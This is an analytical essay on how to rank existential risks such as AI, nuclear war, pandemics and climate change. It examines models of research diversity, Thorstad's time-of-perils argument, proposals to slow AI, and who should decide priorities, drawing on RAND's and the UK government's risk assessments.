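The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction and catastrophe separately, so its forecasts offer a rough test of whether different values change the order of real risks. People who care most about future generations will look at the extinction forecasts, while people who care most about deaths will give more weight to the catastrophe forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both put AI above engineered pathogens on both measures, but where nuclear war ranks relative to each of these depends on the measure or the group. Ecocentrists might also put AI above engineered pathogens if they expect an AI that displaced humanity to take over land and energy that a pathogen that killed only humans would leave to other species. Someone who thought digital minds could live good lives might disagree, since an AI catastrophe could leave many such minds behind.

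The experts rank AI above nuclear war for both catastrophe and extinction, but the superforecasters rank nuclear war first for catastrophe. If only deaths count, the superforecasters' order depends on how many people die in catastrophes that fall short of extinction. If each of these kills 800 million people, AI causes about 44 million expected deaths and nuclear war about 37 million. Nuclear war ranks first if the typical toll is above roughly 1.1 billion. People who agree that only deaths matter could therefore still disagree about the order. Counting future generations would put AI clearly ahead.

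Nuclear war and engineered pathogens are harder to rank. The experts rank pathogens above nuclear war for extinction but below it for catastrophe, so their order depends on how much worse extinction is than the death of a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters rank nuclear war higher on both measures.

Climate change is the clearest case where values alone can reverse the order. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* describes climate change as tremendously harmful but not very likely to cause human extinction, though it may contribute to other extinction threats. Someone who accepts this could still rank climate change above AI because its harms are already happening and fall heavily on poor people and wild species, while a longtermist could put AI first. The order of climate change and nuclear war is even less secure. Ord's 2020 estimates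 for the two are equal, so on those figures almost any additional concern would decide between them.

Nuclear war probably ranks above an asteroid impact under nearly every set of values. Both could darken the sky, starve people and damage ecosystems, and a large war is far more likely this century than a large impact.

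## Does a more diverse research community find out more?

Better research might let us rank two risks when present evidence doesn't. Pluralists expect a diverse community to do that research better, which is partly why the 2023 statement recommended hedging between approaches. Philosophers and economists have modelled this idea mathematically. In most of their models, diversity helps under some conditions and does harm under others, so the models are useful only if we can tell which conditions hold in the study of existential risk.

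### Dividing researchers between methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists trying to work out the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography gives each chemist a better chance than building models by guesswork, so every rational chemist chooses crystallography, and if crystallography fails, nobody will have tried anything else.

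Kitcher described each method by how its chance of success grows with the number of people using it. One of his formulas is:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of researchers, p is the ceiling that the chance approaches as n grows, and k measures how quickly it does so.

Suppose a hundred researchers can choose between two independent methods. The first has a ceiling of 80% and the second a ceiling of 40%, with k equal to 1/20 for both. If all hundred use the first method, the chance of success is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−5)), or 79%. Moving thirty of them to the second method lowers the first method's chance by less than two percentage points, to about 78%, and gives the second a chance of about 31%. The community then fails only if both methods fail, which has a probability of 0.22 × 0.69, or about 15%, so the split raises the chance of success to 85%.

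The table shows how the result changes when the second method has a lower ceiling.

| Researchers on first and second method | Second ceiling 40% | Second ceiling 10% | Second ceiling 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| 90 and 10 | 82% | 80% | 79% |
| 70 and 30 | 85% | 79% | 78% |
| 50 and 50 | 83% | 76% | 74% |

Assigning one researcher to the second method is worthwhile only if the ceiling is above about 3%, so at 1% even one is too many. Assigning thirty is worthwhile only if the ceiling is above about 11%. In this model, pluralism helps when the added approach is promising enough, and the more promising it is, the more people should work on it.

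A funder may not know the ceiling. Suppose there is a one in four chance that it is 40% and otherwise it is 1%. The average ceiling is then almost 11%, and a 70/30 split does about as well as putting everyone on the first method. If the chance of a 40% ceiling is any higher, the split is better. Funders can therefore reasonably support a method that will probably be nearly useless, provided there is a fair chance that it is good. They still need some reason to think it has that chance, and a threshold for ideas worth pursuing is meant to address this problem.

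The value of a second method also depends on whether it succeeds where the first fails. Kitcher simplified his algebra by assuming that the two methods could never both succeed. Under that assumption, a second method with a ceiling of only 1% deserves six of the hundred researchers. It would add almost nothing if it worked only where the first also worked. So a center that wants to diversify should look for approaches that fail for different reasons, and it won't necessarily find them by hiring from another discipline. An economist and an engineer who both start from the same survey of AI researchers will both go wrong if the survey is misleading.

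Kitcher thought that self-interested researchers could still divide themselves sensibly between methods. If everyone using a successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, some will leave the crowded method for the one with fewer competitors. In the first example, with a separate prize for each method, self-interested researchers would settle at about 72 on the first method and 28 on the second, close to the best split. Stubbornness can have the same effect. Kitcher's example is Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when most geologists thought physics had ruled it out.

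Researchers divide themselves among projects less well when they know less about what their colleagues are doing or how hard the projects are. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easy project and a harder one. When everyone could see what the others were doing, they divided themselves well, with most on the harder project. Muldoon and Weisberg then let each researcher see only colleagues within a certain distance. Once that distance fell to half of the maximum, most researchers chose the easy project, and below about 30% of the maximum nobody worked on the hard one. In another test, the researchers had different beliefs about how hard the projects were. Even when these beliefs were right on average, up to 12% of the researchers ended up on the wrong project.

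Existential risk studies is small enough that people probably have a fair idea of who is working on what. They know much less about which approaches will succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that anyone can know this in advance, even in ordinary science, and think such probabilities are best understood as bets. They still believe that scientific communities are often right to hedge. But if their results carry over to this field, researchers won't spread themselves sensibly across approaches without help, so someone will have to fund neglected approaches deliberately, and that funder will also be making a bet.

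### When the answer is urgent

Kitcher also considered a choice between rival theories, where delay has a price. In his model, a community that puts everyone on the more probable theory gains a lot if the theory is true and loses the same amount if it is false. A community that divides its work gains less, and only if one theory overcomes its problems while the other does not. If both theories get enough researchers, dividing the work is better when:

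(chance that the true theory overcomes its problems) × (value of settling the question later) > (difference in probability between the theories) × (value of being right straight away)

Suppose being right straight away is worth 100, being wrong is worth −100, and settling the question later is worth 50. If the true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its problems, dividing the work between two theories is worth 25. When the theories have probabilities of 60% and 40%, committing to the more probable one is worth 20, so the community should divide the work. At 70% and 30%, committing is worth 40, so the community should commit to the more probable theory.

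People who think advanced AI may arrive within a few years will put little value on an answer that takes twenty. They can accept Kitcher's model and still want most researchers to work on the theory that looks best now. Pluralists who think the theories are nearly level, or that there is more time, can use the same model to argue for dividing researchers more evenly. The two sides then disagree about the model's inputs, and both can accept that diversity can be useful.

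### Slower agreement

To study how quickly researchers should share their results, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who repeatedly choose between two options, such as two medical treatments (*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, 2010). They use the one that looks better, observe what happens and learn from the colleagues they are in contact with. He found that communities whose members had fewer contacts often took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option.

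An invented example shows why. An old treatment is known to help 50% of patients, and a new one helps 60%, though nobody knows this yet. Five clinics each try the new treatment on ten patients and drop it if fewer than half recover. If they pool their fifty results before deciding, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than half of the patients recover and all five clinics drop the better treatment. Nobody would then be using it, so no new evidence could correct the mistake. If each clinic looks only at its own ten patients, it has a 17% chance of dropping the treatment, but the chance that all five drop it is only about 1 in 8,000. Any clinic that keeps using it will go on producing evidence that can later persuade the rest.

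Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. If a few more researchers had missed the 1954 study or refused to believe it, patients might have had an effective treatment decades earlier.

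Researchers who start with strong opinions can provide the same protection as limited contact, because they keep working on an option after a few bad results. Zollman found that combining the two is harmful, since stubborn researchers who rarely hear from one another may take far too long to agree. His result therefore favors disagreement that eventually ends.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later reran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that the benefit of limited contact depends on quite narrow conditions (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Limiting contact helped mainly when the problem was hard, that is, when the community was small, each researcher collected few results and the two options were nearly equally good. When the problem was easier, limiting contact mostly delayed the right answer.

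Existential risk studies looks like a hard problem by these standards, because the field has little evidence and a small community whose members read the same forums and know one another's estimates. That gives some support to the pluralists' fear of "premature convergence". But the researchers in Zollman's model recover from error because the better option keeps producing better results and someone records them. A minority that believes in a neglected risk for thirty years may collect no evidence that could persuade the others or itself.

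### Diversity against ability

The most famous claim in this literature is that diverse groups can beat groups of the ablest people. Lu Hong and Scott Page made it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated problem solvers searching for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checked the positions that far ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one.

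Hong and Page compared a team of the ten solvers who did best alone with a team of ten picked at random. Team members took turns, each starting where the last had got stuck. The random team usually finished about two points higher out of 100. The best solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. If step lengths run from 1 to 12, a random team of ten has on average more than eleven of the twelve lengths among its members.

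Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that it is trivial once its assumptions are clear. The theorem assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver can do better. A large enough random group will therefore always include someone who can improve on the current solution, so it always finds the best one. The group of "best" solvers may be many copies of one solver, who sometimes gets stuck, so the assumptions alone ensure that the random group wins. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the benefits of adding randomness to a search, and was not evidence about diversity among people.

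The simulation also depends on an unusual kind of problem. Because the values around the ring are random, a solver's performance on one ring is a poor predictor of its performance on another. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues made neighboring values more alike, so that skill carried over between problems. The teams of top performers then often beat the random teams.

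Thompson's criticism is convincing against anyone who cites the theorem as proof that diversity beats ability. It doesn't undermine the smaller claim that the tenth person with the same skills may add less than a less able person with different ones. Kitcher's model relies on the same diminishing returns.

It is also difficult to choose researchers on ability alone. Hong and Page could identify the best solvers because they had tested all of them. Nobody has a record of who is good at judging extinction risks, so a funder who wants to hire the best people has to rely on substitutes such as a candidate's university, publications or reputation in the field. These may well indicate general ability, but they are also likely to favor candidates who think like those doing the hiring.

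### Creativity without feedback

In all of these models, the researchers know their options from the start. Kitcher's chemists know both methods, and Zollman's doctors know both treatments. Adrian Currie argues for creativity because the list of dangers may be incomplete, with some that haven't occurred to anyone. Methodical work close to existing ideas will improve estimates for familiar hazards, but is unlikely to identify a hazard or remedy that nobody has considered.

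Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives suit the problem it faces, and he doesn't claim that every field should reward the same kind of work. A field with a settled method and plenty of data may do best by rewarding careful, incremental work. Existential risk studies has neither, so on his view it should reward people for exploring distant ideas even when most of them lead nowhere.

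Currie's argument is the best reason to think that diversity matters more in existential risk research than in most fields. However, it specifically supports a diversity of ideas about hazards, mechanisms and remedies. People with different ethical views or from different countries may bring such ideas, but the argument doesn't show that they will.

It also leaves open how the field would pick out the good ideas afterward. Kitcher assumed that people can recognize any answer as right or wrong once they have it. The doctors in Zollman's model see whether patients recover, and the solvers in Hong and Page's model always know whether a step has improved their solution. Researchers on existential risk mostly lack this kind of feedback. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts, and survival is very weak evidence. If a researcher finds two theories equally credible, and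 one puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 10% while the other puts it at 0.1%, a century of survival should lower the researcher's confidence in the first theory only from 50% to 47%.

Without feedback, a more varied community may produce more opinions without getting any closer to the truth. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a reason to worry about this, since months of argument between experts and superforecasters changed neither group's views much.

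Researchers can get feedback in some parts of the field. Engineers can test whether a filter stops a pathogen, agronomists can test whether crops grow in dim light, and computer scientists can test whether a safety technique works on today's AI systems. Forecasts about the next few years can be compared with what happens, and other people can check a mathematical argument line by line. The models support diversity most strongly in these parts of the field, where a good idea from an unexpected source can be shown to work. They support it much less for the largest questions, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction, and the ranking depends most on those questions.

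### Thorstad's result

The philosopher David Thorstad signed the 2023 statement while working at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. A year earlier, he had made an important challenge to the field's priorities, with an argument that anyone could check. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) questioned the common assumption that high existential risk makes reducing it more valuable. He later published a revised version as *High risk, low reward*.

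Thorstad started from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The value of the action is therefore:

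(f × r) × (v/r) = fv

The value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on r, the size of the risk. If r is 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries of human life, so the gain is half a century. If r is 2%, halving it adds only one point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is still half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century of human life.

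Bostrom assumed room for 10^16 future lives when he calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives. If every century instead carries a 20% risk and contains 10 billion lives, survival is worth about 50 billion lives, and the same reduction saves 500.

Thorstad tried several changes to the model. If each century is worth more than the last, rising in equal steps, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half of the present century. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only five ninths of a century. Assuming that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall and stay low, restores very large values. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if that risk is 20% per century during the perilous period.

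| Risk per century afterward | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dispute then depends on whether the danger will be both short and followed by lasting safety. *High risk, low reward* examines three arguments for expecting this. In one, Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad answers that they don't explain how this would reduce risk by enough. Uniting the world's countries, for example, would give a single government reason to protect everyone. But for a country that already contains 5% of humanity, unity would make existential risk at most twenty times as important, far less than the argument needs. In another, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, since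 they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one toward it.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perilous period by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk, because he considered the questions too difficult for one paper. This is a large gap, because many people who rank AI as the greatest risk believe it will either destroy humanity or make it much safer. If they are right, the perilous period could be very short, and surviving it would have enormous value under Thorstad's own formula.

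His result weakens the case for ranking extinction risks far above poverty or disease, and above catastrophes that humanity would survive. Vanderbilt University, where he now teaches, reports his suggestion that some longtermist money might do more good in traditional causes. But the result barely affects how AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war rank against each other as extinction risks, because a given increase in humanity's chance of survival is worth the same whichever risk is reduced, unless a project also lowers the risk in later centuries.

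This case is mixed evidence about pluralism. Thorstad was a dissenter, and the field had good reason to want one. Ord had already published the basic model, but it took a skeptic to press its consequences this far. Yet Thorstad deliberately accepted expected value and total utilitarianism to meet his opponent, the pessimist, "on her own turf". His argument gained much of its force from using his opponents' methods, since they couldn't dismiss it as a difference of values. It also led to more work of the same kind. Muñoz Morán extended the model in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, using more realistic patterns of risk and growth to see when reducing risk should be a global priority. Thorstad (2024) later argued in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that three common errors in such calculations make the value of reducing risk look much too high.

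So the episode supports hiring and funding people who disagree with the majority, but it is weak evidence about whether they need different methods. Thorstad did this work while employed at one of the institutes closest to effective altruism, which is also some evidence that the field was more open to criticism than its critics believed.

### The neglect of slowing AI

Pluralists have their own test case in the field's neglect of slowing AI. Cremer and Kemp criticized this neglect in 2021, and Futerman raised it again in 2023 in the discussion under the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*.

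Cremer and Kemp blamed what they called technological determinism, the belief that people can do little to stop a powerful technology from arriving. Bostrom, for example, conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain every important technology unless development stops. He recommended "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Cremer and Kemp doubted that this would be easier than a ban. They pointed out that a 1976 treaty banned the use of weather modification as a weapon after the United States had used it in Vietnam, and that the treaty seems to have curtailed further research. They also suspected that AI was a special case because the field's founders wanted what it might bring.

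They were not the first to raise the idea. The computer scientist Bill Joy had called for giving up some dangerous lines of research in *Wired* magazine in 2000. But the work that turned it into a serious proposal for AI mostly came later:

- **August 2022:** Matthijs Maas, who would sign the pluralist statement a year later, published *Paths Untaken*, on the history of technologies that people chose not to develop and its lessons for AI.
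- **December 2022:** Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She went through the reasons her colleagues gave for ignoring the option and found most of them weak.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, an organization devoted to existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt the same month.
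- **October 2025:** The institute followed with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

By September 2026, even some AI developers supported some form of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for industry and governments to coordinate on the pace of development. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed his suggestion. Support was wide but not universal, and pacing development is much weaker than the halt Yudkowsky wanted.

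Pluralists think this history proves them right. They identified a gap, the field's leading texts had dismissed or barely discussed the remedy, and within five years that remedy was a mainstream position. Grace's essay supports their case because she also thought the community had rejected the idea without examining it. Her evidence came largely from outside the study of AI. She listed technologies that people had slowed or avoided, including human cloning, genetic modification and geoengineering. Geoengineering is the subject Futerman thought AI researchers should have been discussing.

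People who favor concentration can read the same history differently. Apart from Maas, the people who developed the proposal came mostly from the community the pluralists were criticizing. Grace, Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute had worried about AI for years, and their conviction that it was among the greatest dangers gave them a reason to propose something so drastic. Cremer and Kemp had noticed that the option was missing, but they had not worked out how a pause would operate or who would enforce it. On this reading, a pause had looked politically hopeless, and people began to consider it because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and a wave of public warnings followed.

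The work by Maas and Grace came after the 2021 complaint, but that doesn't show that the complaint caused it. Grace published her essay about three weeks after ChatGPT came out, too soon for the change in public opinion to explain it, though that change probably explains much of the attention the idea received afterward. Wide support doesn't show that slowing AI is wise, so the case shows only that the field gave too little study to a remedy that many informed people now take seriously.

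The evidence fits one part of the pluralist case quite well. Examples from biology, arms control and climate research helped people see that restraint was possible, and a community that knew those subjects better might have seen it sooner. But the evidence doesn't support spreading money evenly across risks, since most of the people who made slowing AI a serious option had already decided that AI was the top priority.

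## Who should decide which risks come first?

Good research can inform the choice between risks, but it doesn't give researchers the right to choose for everyone else. Ranking risks depends partly on values, and the resulting policies may constrain people who had no part in the research. Cremer and Kemp therefore want ordinary citizens to help decide which risks are worth taking and which to prevent.

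### Cremer and Kemp's argument

Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Existential risk research concerns the future of the whole species, so everyone has a stake in it.
2. The field's founding outlook, the techno-utopian approach, is rare among the people whose future it concerns.
3. Researchers who hold this outlook already influence governments.
4. Nobody knows which moral view is right, so it is risky to rely on a single unusual one.
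5. Citizens should therefore judge the field's recommendations before governments adopt them.

Cremer and Kemp cite the survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists to show that the outlook is rare. Total utilitarians are one kind of consequentialist, so they must be rarer still. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

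This evidence is fairly weak. Philosophers aren't a representative sample of humanity, and they don't agree on a moral theory, so a field built on any one theory would look unrepresentative by that measure. The transhumanist survey covered members of an association, not existential risk researchers, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. In their experiments, Schubert and colleagues found a gap between the public and people focused on existential risk, which is better evidence for the same conclusion.

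Cremer and Kemp respond to the possible objection that scholars only write papers and don't make decisions. They say that a report by the UN Secretary-General has referred to existential risks, that Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was British prime minister, and that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, passes leading researchers' advice to the British government. These examples show that researchers have access to governments, but not that they control policy, as defenders of specialization also point out.

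Cremer and Kemp call the field of existential risk elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. By that definition, any panel of earthquake engineers with the power to set building codes is also an elite. Cremer and Kemp worry that existential risk researchers also judge which futures are worth having, which a degree doesn't qualify anyone to do for other people.

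They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Their fourth step therefore supports consulting several moral views, but a single philosopher could do that by imagining a moral parliament. The case for involving real citizens also needs the premise that people have a right to decide or that they would decide better.

### A right to decide, or a way to decide better

Cremer and Kemp think avoiding extinction and shaping the distant future are shared projects, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs compelling reasons. On this view, people are owed a say in the decision. Cremer and Kemp also argue from results, because they expect democratic groups to make better judgments and block dangerous policies.

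The difference matters if citizens choose badly. Suppose an expert panel's priorities would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, and a citizens' assembly's by one. Someone who values democracy only for its results should then support the panel. Someone who thinks people have a right to decide could still support the assembly, just as many people would keep elections even if an unelected committee could run the economy slightly better. But supporting the assembly would mean accepting an extra percentage point of risk, which is a lot when the catastrophe could be extinction.

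People have a stronger right to a say in decisions that bind them. A law that closes laboratories or puts citizens under surveillance binds people, whereas a foundation that pays for asteroid detection takes nothing from those who would have preferred malaria nets, so they have little claim to vote on the grant. The argument from rights is therefore much stronger for public policy than for research topics or private gifts, although private money can also pay for advice that governments later follow.

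Cremer and Kemp base their claim that democratic groups judge better on Hong and Page's simulation and on Landemore's work, which builds on it. An assembly comparing AI with nuclear war would lack the clear feedback that the solvers in that simulation had. Cremer and Kemp also cite more relevant political research, which finds that democracies prevent famines (though not malnutrition) and make war less likely, and that giving women the vote reduces violent conflict further. But these studies compare systems of government, so they don't show that an assembly within a democracy would rank risks better than a panel of specialists.

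The argument from safety is more convincing. Cremer and Kemp think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilization, although doing so could have the higher expected value. They would put policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies and then wait for a larger group of citizens to approve them. This would probably stop the most extreme proposals, but a veto doesn't rank the options that remain. It can also block good policies, and Cremer and Kemp note that many people complain the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

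### People who can't vote yet

Longtermists can reply that a vote among people alive today leaves out nearly everyone with a stake in the result. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organization RAND for the US government, cite an estimate that 80 trillion more people could live in the future, about 10,000 for each person alive today.

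Willis and colleagues also report the opposite complaint, from the political scientist Joseph Nye, that utilitarianism would create a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Counting people can't settle the matter, because the number of future people depends on what we do now, and ethical views differ on whether people who may never exist have any claim on us.

Nobody can ask future people what they want, either. Longtermists can reasonably assume that future people would want a habitable planet, but not that they would want to live in space or as digital minds. The argument therefore gives an assembly a good reason to appoint some members to speak for future generations, but not a reason to let longtermists decide for them.

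Cremer and Kemp expect living voters to protect the future out of self-interest, since a global catastrophe would kill many of them too. They cite surveys in which the public showed little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. Self-interest gives voters good reason to guard against dangers that may strike within a few decades, but much less reason to spend money on a danger that is two centuries away.

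### When experts and majorities disagree

The critic John Halstead raised a different problem in the comments on the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. He thought Futerman wanted both radical democratic control of decisions and deference to experts. Futerman agreed that the two were in tension and said he had not resolved the tension.

Halstead then gave an example in which most voters are climate skeptics and want to repeal all climate policy. A consistent radical democrat would have to accept the repeal, while someone who defers to peer-reviewed science would have to oppose it. Halstead didn't think anyone could hold both positions. Futerman's next reply was about the uses of peer review and didn't resolve the example.

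Futerman questions how far anyone can be an expert on existential risk, because the events have never happened. He says this sets him apart from Kemp and Thorstad, who both trust expertise more. His doubt eases the tension between deferring to experts and deciding by majority, since there is less reason to defer to experts who know little. But weak expertise doesn't mean that a majority knows more, and a vote won't reveal whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10% if specialists can't say.

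CSER's Cambridge principles suggest a partial solution: let scientists measure a threat and give everyone a say in the response. In Halstead's example, voters could then refuse to pay for lower emissions, but they would not vote on how much warming to expect. Someone who believes in democracy could accept the repeal as legitimate and still think it was a bad decision.

This division of labor works less well when facts and values are hard to separate. Someone has to decide how severe a disaster must be to count, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed that this choice can change which risk comes first. The division also gives no guidance when the experts disagree, as experts and superforecasters did about AI. An assembly would then have to choose whom to believe, which is close to judging the science.

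### Supreme threats and exceptional powers

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn about what governments may do once they accept that humanity faces a supreme threat. They draw on securitization theory, which scholars known as the Copenhagen School developed to explain how politicians use the language of security. According to the theory, if a leader convinces an audience that the survival of something they value, such as the nation, is under threat, the leader can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

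Hobson and Corry were responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed in 2020 to extend this way of thinking from the nation to humanity. They admire his work but see three dangers in the proposal:

- **Humanity:** Treating humanity as a single thing to protect hides differences in who causes the dangers and who suffers from them. Powerful states may also present their own interests as everyone's.
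- **Risk:** A threat is direct and looming, while a risk may be only a condition that makes some future harm possible. Governments that try to secure people against every such condition may never run out of reasons for new security measures.
- **Scale:** Security practices grew up around sovereign states. Moving them to the planetary level could put a "global security elite" in charge, working through the existing hierarchy of states.

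Cremer and Kemp give historical examples of similar dangers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, allowing the government to detain migrants indefinitely without criminal prosecution. During the Cold War, fear of a sudden attack was used to justify giving the US president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity and size of the disaster. That finding is only a correlation, and countries with many emergency powers may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier.

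Some researchers have discussed comparable measures themselves. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that a country's decision to develop a technology capable of destroying the biosphere could justify a pre-emptive violation of its sovereignty. His later paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a surveillance system in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. A government could adopt such a system before the devastating technologies he had in mind exist.

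Most of this is an objection to how governments use a ranking, not to ranking itself. Nuclear war was among the greatest dangers of the Cold War, so the mistake, if there was one, was giving one person so much power in response. A ranking can also support measures that reduce governments' power, such as cutting their nuclear arsenals.

Replacing a ranking with a longer, unranked list might make matters worse. Hobson and Corry worry that security measures will spread as increasingly distant risks come to count as threats. A government that recognizes thirty threats to humanity without ranking them has thirty possible grounds for emergency powers and no estimate showing that some of the threats are tiny.

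Researchers who publish a ranking bear some responsibility for its use. The word "existential" already implies that a danger matters more than ordinary politics, and a single confident ranking makes it hard to argue for a milder response. Researchers can make misuse less likely by publishing their uncertainty and by assessing how large a risk is separately from which powers it justifies.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

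The US Congress found one way to divide the work between elected politicians and experts. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on these risks every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, the report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must also assess the most worrying individual threats, with separate estimates where these are "reasonably feasible and credible".

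The law requires the secretary to consult experts and involve a long list of senior officials. It doesn't require the secretary to ask the public, though the secretary may include other stakeholders. Voters therefore take part only through the legislators who passed the law and the committees that receive the report.

Willis and colleagues carried out the assessment by reviewing published research on six hazards. The table gives part of their findings.

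| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "deeply uncertain", depends on human decisions | little data and little rigorous modeling |
| Nuclear war | estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemics | human behavior raises it | strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
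| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely, over 4°C less than 1% | good for near-term temperatures, weaker for tipping points |
| Asteroids and comets | an object about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | a supereruption about every 15,000 years | clear that eruptions happen, less clear when or with what global effects |

The likelihoods can't simply be sorted from highest to lowest, because they describe different events. The figure for nuclear war is the chance that a war happens, not that it destroys civilization, and the climate figures describe temperatures. Willis and colleagues also assess several kinds of harm, including death, damage to ecosystems and the breakdown of institutions, without combining them into one score. They wanted an approach that people with different ethical views could accept.

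Even ranking the two natural hazards, which have the best figures, would require a value judgment. By RAND's figures, supereruptions are about 670 times as frequent as the largest impacts. Even if such an impact killed all 8 billion people, supereruptions would have the higher expected death toll if each killed more than about 12 million. Someone mainly concerned with extinction could still rank impacts first, because Willis and colleagues list human extinction as a possible result of a large impact but not among the main consequences of a supereruption.

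They do compare the hazards in other ways. They expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade, and the risk from the other four to rise, though they can't say by how much for AI. They also chart each hazard by how far its effects would spread and how good the evidence is. On that basis, they recommend plans where the evidence is adequate and research where it isn't.

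They list no measures for responding to or recovering from an AI catastrophe because they consider the possible outcomes too uncertain. They still list ways to make one less likely, including developing safer systems and pausing development until safety protocols exist. Deep uncertainty doesn't lead them to ignore a risk, but it keeps them from saying whether AI should take priority over nuclear war.

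That restraint is reasonable given the evidence, but Congress or an agency will still put some hazards ahead of others when it sets a budget. If nobody has published a ranking, citizens can't see the reasoning behind those choices or challenge it, so declining to rank isn't necessarily more democratic.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* gives a more explicit comparison of the most serious risks to the country, based on their likelihood and impact. It is the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, published on July 14, 2026, adds scenarios for attacks on digital infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

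The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a future pandemic as 5–25% likely and its impact as "catastrophic", assuming that up to half the population develops symptoms. A national power outage is also rated catastrophic but has a low likelihood, so the pandemic ranks higher. When one risk is more likely and another would do more harm, the two ratings alone don't settle the order, so the register gives only a partial ranking.

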